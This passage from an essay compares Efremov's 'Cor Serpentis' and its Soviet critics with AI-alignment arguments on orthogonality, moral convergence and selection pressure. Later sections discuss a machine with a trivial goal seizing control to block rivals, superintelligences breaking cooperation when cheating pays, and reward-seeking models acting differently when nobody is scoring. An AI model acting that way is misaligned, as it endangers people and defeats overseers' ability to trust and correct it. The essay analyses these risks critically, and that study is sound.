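It is remarkable that he doesn't know the number of exceptions, since a captain would need it before trusting strangers. The teacher also mentions worlds where nobody killed anybody but intelligent life still died out naturally. And he admits that some of the planets that destroyed themselves left no evidence of how or why. Efremov's own future history thus includes peaceful peoples who failed to survive, as well as ruins that offer no evidence of what the filter selects for.

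Novokhatskiy (2020), in the Italian article *A Strange Case of Prof. Efremov*, discusses a law that the novel names after Sined Rob, an anagram based on the name of the physicist Dennis Gabor. According to this law, a society that has achieved interplanetary flight either becomes communist or destroys itself, because its technology has outrun its morals. Novokhatskiy argues that Tormans is an exception to the law and so casts doubt on the Soviet doctrine that progress must lead to communism. He quotes Kimi's either-or question without the teacher's correction, which makes the law look stricter than it is in the classroom scene. Still, Tormans is an exception, and Fai Rodis, the historian who leads the expedition, sees it as a society that has somehow halted a development people considered inevitable.

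The settlers' journey matters even more for "Cor Serpentis". Early in the Era of World Unification, while communism was still spreading on Earth, three starships left with people whom one of Efremov's scientists describes as fanatics unwilling to submit to the course of history. They headed for what they thought was a cluster of dark stars near the Sun. It was a flaw in the structure of space, and the ships fell through it to a point hundreds of parsecs away. The settlers knew so little about navigation that they should have died, but by pure chance they emerged close to a planet very like Earth.

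This breaks Moot Ang's rule about who can build starships, since opponents of communism had three while Earth was still uniting. In Efremov's defence, the fugitives had not mastered interstellar flight and survived only by luck, but this supports only a weaker rule, that people like these will hardly ever arrive. In the example, the warlike rate rises from zero to some small number that Efremov's teacher cannot supply.

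Tormans is also at peace, of a kind. Novokhatskiy recounts that its wars ended after a final battle between the rulers of its two hemispheres, which left one government in control of everyone. That government, the Council of Four, makes most workers die at 25 and uses hypnosis to enforce obedience. Nobody aboard the *Tellur* considered the possibility of an orderly tyranny like this.

Efremov does suggest why such a planet might not threaten its neighbours. The Council forbids interstellar flight and contact with aliens, and he describes a general tendency for imperfect societies to isolate themselves to survive. If that were true everywhere, no tyranny would be starfaring. This is plausible for rulers who fear what their subjects might learn, but such rulers could also decide that destroying the aliens was safer than hiding from them. Human empires have often been both secretive and expansionist.

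The conduct of the visitors from Earth further complicates the claim that starfaring civilizations must be benevolent. Before they leave, the chairman of the council sending them says they cannot use force and must come as doctors. Asked what happens if the patients refuse, he reluctantly answers that another academy is studying the possibilities. In the end, Novokhatskiy notes, the Council of Four lets the ship land only under the threat of force. An essay in the magazine *F&SF* quotes the novel's rule that a state that blocks its people's way to knowledge is to be destroyed. The visitors want to free the people of Tormans and refuse to arm the rebels, but their benevolent civilization is as dangerous to the planet's rulers as anything Leinster's skipper feared.

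Tormans eventually frees itself, with help from what the expedition left behind, and will join the Great Ring. By then the planet had been an exception for some two thousand years, and a starship could have visited at any time, though a believer in historical necessity could say that the law held in the end. The happy ending evidently did not reassure Soviet officials, who banned the book almost as soon as it appeared, according to the SF Encyclopedia. Novokhatskiy points to many details of life on Tormans that Soviet readers would have recognized from home.

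### Lem, the Strugatskys and human nature

Doubts about linking technology to social progress predate Efremov's novella. According to Tenyakova, the poet Valery Bryusov was the first Russian writer to express them, in *The Mountain of Stars*, a novel about a colony of slave-keeping Martians that he wrote between 1895 and 1899. It was not published until 1975, so Efremov probably didn't know about it.

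Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, was much harsher. Sergeev reports in the Russian article *Stanisław Lem and Ivan Efremov* that Lem called "The Heart of the Serpent" a fatal blunder in a letter of January 1964. Lem found Efremov's work incredibly anthropocentric and thought this inexcusable in a trained palaeontologist. He once exaggerated by claiming that Efremov expected aliens to be white, although the novella's fluorine people are grey. In Lem's own novels, from *Eden* to *Fiasco*, attempts at contact fail.

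Sergeev traces the quarrel between Efremov and Lem to a disagreement about human nature. Efremov believed that humans are good by nature and that evil comes from bad upbringing and bad institutions. If so, a society that has fixed both has removed the causes of cruelty, and its members should be kind to strangers as well. Lem thought that people are inclined to evil as well as good, that some evil has no motive beyond itself, and that upbringing and heredity can only hold it in check. On that view, a civilization might restrain itself well enough to survive and reach the stars, then meet others toward whom it felt no need for restraint.

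The brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the leading Soviet science fiction writers of the next generation, answered Efremov mostly through their stories. Tenyakova finds an implicit argument with *Andromeda* in their work, where contact with aliens often goes badly and sometimes ends in disaster. They also invented the "progressors", agents who interfere in less advanced civilizations because they feel a moral duty to improve them. The brothers regarded these well-meaning agents as fanatics and missionaries. In 1967 Efremov told Arkady that the brothers' recent books filled him with physical disgust, though he and Arkady were on speaking terms again by the early 1970s.

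Efremov and Lem never met, although Lem visited the Soviet Union three times from 1962 onwards. Lem heard from many people that Efremov wanted to see him, and wondered whether illness had kept Efremov away. Efremov had decided not to go. He suspected Lem of arrogance, and thought Lem would have written first if he seriously wanted a meeting.

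## How the argument compares with moral convergence and the orthogonality thesis

Efremov and Lem disagreed about human nature. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have since taken up the more general question of whether any mind, human or not, tends to become good as it grows more intelligent. Some of them expect moral convergence, meaning that different minds or societies will come to share the same values as they become more intelligent, informed or reflective. The best-known challenge to this idea is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

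### What the thesis says about strangers

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He mainly argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. An agent could use great intelligence to cure diseases, calculate the decimals of pi forever, or count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind, which could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

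The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom adds that a combination of mind and goal may be logically possible but hard to build. He also expects aliens to be less strange than machines could be, because evolution would probably have given them motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring. A social species might also resent free-riders and feel loyal to its own group. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still think that most starfaring aliens are friendly, although loyalty to one's own group is consistent with cruelty to outsiders.

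Kari Ram first objects in the novella that the strangers might look human and still be cruel. His objection resembles the orthogonality thesis, which Moot Ang contradicts by appealing to a universal logic. On Bostrom's view, cruel strangers could reason exactly as the *Tellur*'s crew do but want something else.

Moot Ang and Bostrom may mean different things by reason. Bostrom sets aside richer ideas of rationality, on which some desires are irrational in themselves. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. That may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom could likewise grant that anybody who masters dialectical logic gives up war, but question why a people would need dialectical logic to build a starship.

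Efremov answers this with the warp ship in "Cor Serpentis". The astronauts say that the ship seemed to defy the conventional laws of motion, and they count it among the problems that looked insoluble to mathematical logic. If only dialectical thinkers can invent such a ship, anyone who arrives in one must have the kind of mind that rejects war. But this argument depends on a fact about engineering that Efremov made up. Even in his own story, slower ships had reached several nearby stars before anyone invented the warp drive.

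### Discovering what is right

A more direct defence of Moot Ang would be that moral questions have true answers, which a good enough mind will find and act on. Socrates argues in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who knows what is best does anything else. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* applies a similar idea to AI. Moral realism is the view that there are facts about morality. According to the essay, intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, so it should tend to bring true moral beliefs too. Believing that an act is wrong is a very good reason not to do it, so on this argument superintelligent agents, which would far surpass any human, are very likely to be moral.

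The claim about discovery has some support. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. It adds that AIs that fell short would probably still get closer than humans do.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that an agent could judge its own goal to be bad and keep it anyway. His example is a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer changed that goal, he might join the opposing team and make his old one less likely to win, so he has a reason to keep it. An agent that wants something terrible has the same reason not to change. Dung therefore expects a superintelligence to keep bad final goals in most situations, however well it can reason about morality.

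A believer in moral discovery can reply that moral judgements, unlike other knowledge, motivate whoever makes them, a view philosophers call moral internalism. Bostrom suggests two ways an agent could still be both brilliant and bad. Fully grasping a moral fact might require a faculty that a superb planner could lack, or the agent might grasp the fact but have other desires strong enough to override it.

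If high intelligence always brought moral insight, and that insight always overrode other motives, a brilliant villain would be impossible and the orthogonality thesis would be false. The essay on moral realism has weaker premises, which describe correlations. They would count against Stuart Armstrong's version of the thesis, which the essay attacks and which holds that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals. They would not refute Bostrom's version, because a correlation can make brilliant villains rare without ruling them out. Moot Ang told Kari that danger was out of the question, which would require such villains to be impossible.

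His reason was that thought everywhere reflects the same laws of nature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, has answered that kind of argument in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. When a mind has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions, but reality does not correct a goal in the same way. A crew would need sound physics to reach the carbon star, but it could get there with bad values.

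Carlsmith then asks whether even human values would converge if people thought about them for long enough. He says this is a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky thinks a future in which people relived one perfect experience forever, or spent their lives in a pleasant simulation, would be nearly worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care about preventing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a track through the city and then end in towns far apart.

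Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would shape the future well, is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with absolute power, and doesn't conclude that people are hopelessly at odds. But his doubt is a problem for Efremov's argument. A people that has been rich, secure and thoughtful for thousands of years has developed far in its own direction, so differences between peoples may be largest at the highest stage of development.

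### Selection that rewards something else

The survival filter gives Efremov a reply to Yudkowsky. If warlike peoples destroy themselves, selection does work against some goals. This reply is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a cruel and brilliant species could exist but not last. But the reply works only if selection favours the values that Efremov hoped for.

The British philosopher Nick Land rejects orthogonality but does not expect advanced minds to be benevolent. Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as survival, better technology and more resources. Land thinks these means are the only final goals that last. He argues that every final value in nature began as a means that evolution exaggerated, and that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will out-compete a mind that serves anything else. Some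 object that such minds would doom humanity, and Land answers that fearing this outcome is no reason to think him wrong. Like Moot Ang, he expects advanced minds to converge, but the minds he describes have no reason to welcome strangers.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an online essay, defends a version of Land's view. It grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that a mind which keeps improving itself would keep a trivial goal it picked up in training. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. It would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and keep caring about paperclips after it realized the goal was an accident. The essay argues that these burdens would put it at a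 disadvantage against rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. The author does not claim that this would benefit humans, and tells a commenter that the essay does not argue that peaceful coexistence is likely.

In the online discussion, one critic objected that the orthogonality thesis, even in its strong form, is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not about which goals would win a competition. The critic called the claim that all goals are equally likely to win trivially false. This objection seems right, so the essay is actually arguing against a prediction about which minds will arise.

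Another commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence, pointing out that ants are very successful and that a world where agents are easy to copy might favour vast numbers of simple, fast-changing ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans to rule the world, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

The hardest problem for the essay is that a machine with a trivial goal might need to win only once, if it could then stop any rival from arising. The author admits that this could happen but thinks that keeping control would require ever more intelligence. He points out that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds without escaping selection. The comparison is not very strong, because emperors had to rule through heirs and officials who had their own ambitions, whereas a machine might be able to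 copy its goal into every successor. The author doubts that real machines could preserve their goals so perfectly, and nobody has yet settled whether they could.

Land and Efremov both infer what starfarers want by asking which ones would survive. They reach opposite answers because Efremov imagines peoples at risk of destroying themselves, while Land imagines minds at risk of losing to a rival. A real civilization could face both dangers at once, and the restraint that kept it from destroying itself might leave it weak against a neighbour.

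### When cooperation pays

Strangers might also behave well out of self-interest, without being good. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity probably shares the cosmos with a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or a god. Its members may have settled on common norms, much as states adopted the Geneva Conventions. The idea resembles Efremov's Great Circle, though Bostrom is much less sure how united the members would be.

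He describes several ways such norms could form. The members might come to want the same things as they develop. They might meet and bargain or, if they are too far apart to meet, each might adjust its conduct to what it predicts the others will do. Even enemies could support a norm, just as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

Bargaining of this kind is compatible with orthogonality because it does not require the members to have good final goals. An agent that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would keep the peace as long as doing so let it calculate more of them. Bostrom warned in his earlier paper that if such an agent came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once. In the later paper he expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms when doing so is prudent,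 but when the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on their already having moral motives. He adds that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, and a civilization may lose those reasons as it learns more about its own position.

A standard calculation from game theory shows how likely future dealings must be for prudence to deter cheating. In an invented example, two civilizations each earn 3 points per round when they cooperate. A cheat earns 5 points per round until the victim finds out, after which both earn 1 point per round. Let *q* be the chance that their dealings continue for another round, and *n* the number of rounds before the victim finds out. Cheating brings no gain if *q*<sup>*n*</sup> is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is one half. So *q* has to be at least 50% if the victim finds out after one round, and at least 93% if it takes ten.

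Distance makes this worse, because news of a betrayal a thousand light-years away takes a thousand years to arrive. A cheater that can destroy its victim does not have to fear retaliation from it, which is why Leinster's captains could not rely on the benefits of future trade. The rest of the cosmic host might punish the attacker, but only if its members noticed and cared.

Unlike Leinster's crews, two machines that could inspect each other might trust each other without threats. Bostrom notes that an agent able to change its own goals could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. Buck could not let Tommy Dort inspect his mind, so the crews had to use the threat of bombs. Each machine would learn only that the other keeps its word, which is less than benevolence but would have been enough for the skipper.

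In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether a highly intelligent AI would treat people well out of self-interest, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each possibility insufficient or unlikely unless somebody deliberately designed the system that way.

Experiments with language models give a little evidence on whether better reasoning leads to more cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a public goods game. Each player began with 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without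 a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, contributed 20% of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

The result is evidence against the idea that more thought automatically produces more cooperation. In a single round, a calculating egoist would keep the points, and the reasoning model mostly did so. But both models date from 2024 and differ in more than their reasoning, so the result can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

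### Machines without a history

The survival filter is about peoples who have lived through a dangerous period. A machine can reach the stars without having done so. If the ship on the *Tellur*'s screen had carried an artificial mind, the ship would have been evidence about the society that built the mind, but the mind itself need not share that society's past or values.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what an artificial mind will want. We can predict it from the goal its designers intended, if they succeeded in giving it that goal, from human motives, if it is a copy of a human brain that has kept them, or from what nearly any agent would need. A classless society could send out kind machines only if it knew how to build its values into them, and good intentions alone would not give it that skill. Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal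 is to calculate the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

AI might even reverse the filter. A people that destroys itself in a nuclear war never reaches other stars, but one that loses control of its machines might die out and could still leave behind something able to travel. Bostrom argues that an extremely wide range of goals would give a superintelligence without rivals reason to gather resources without limit, and that it would probably send self-copying probes in every direction.

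In the earlier invented example, 200 peaceful civilizations and 20 warlike ones reached the stars, so about 91% of crews were peaceful. If another 100 civilizations had perished and left runaway machines that also reached the stars, the peaceful share would fall to 200 out of 320, or about 63%. It would fall further if the machines spread faster than living crews.

Machines go through their own kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the training tasks are varied, this process may favour strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward could be one of them. A model that seeks reward will treat strangers well where it expects that to score well, and its behaviour in training may not reveal what it would do when nobody is scoring.
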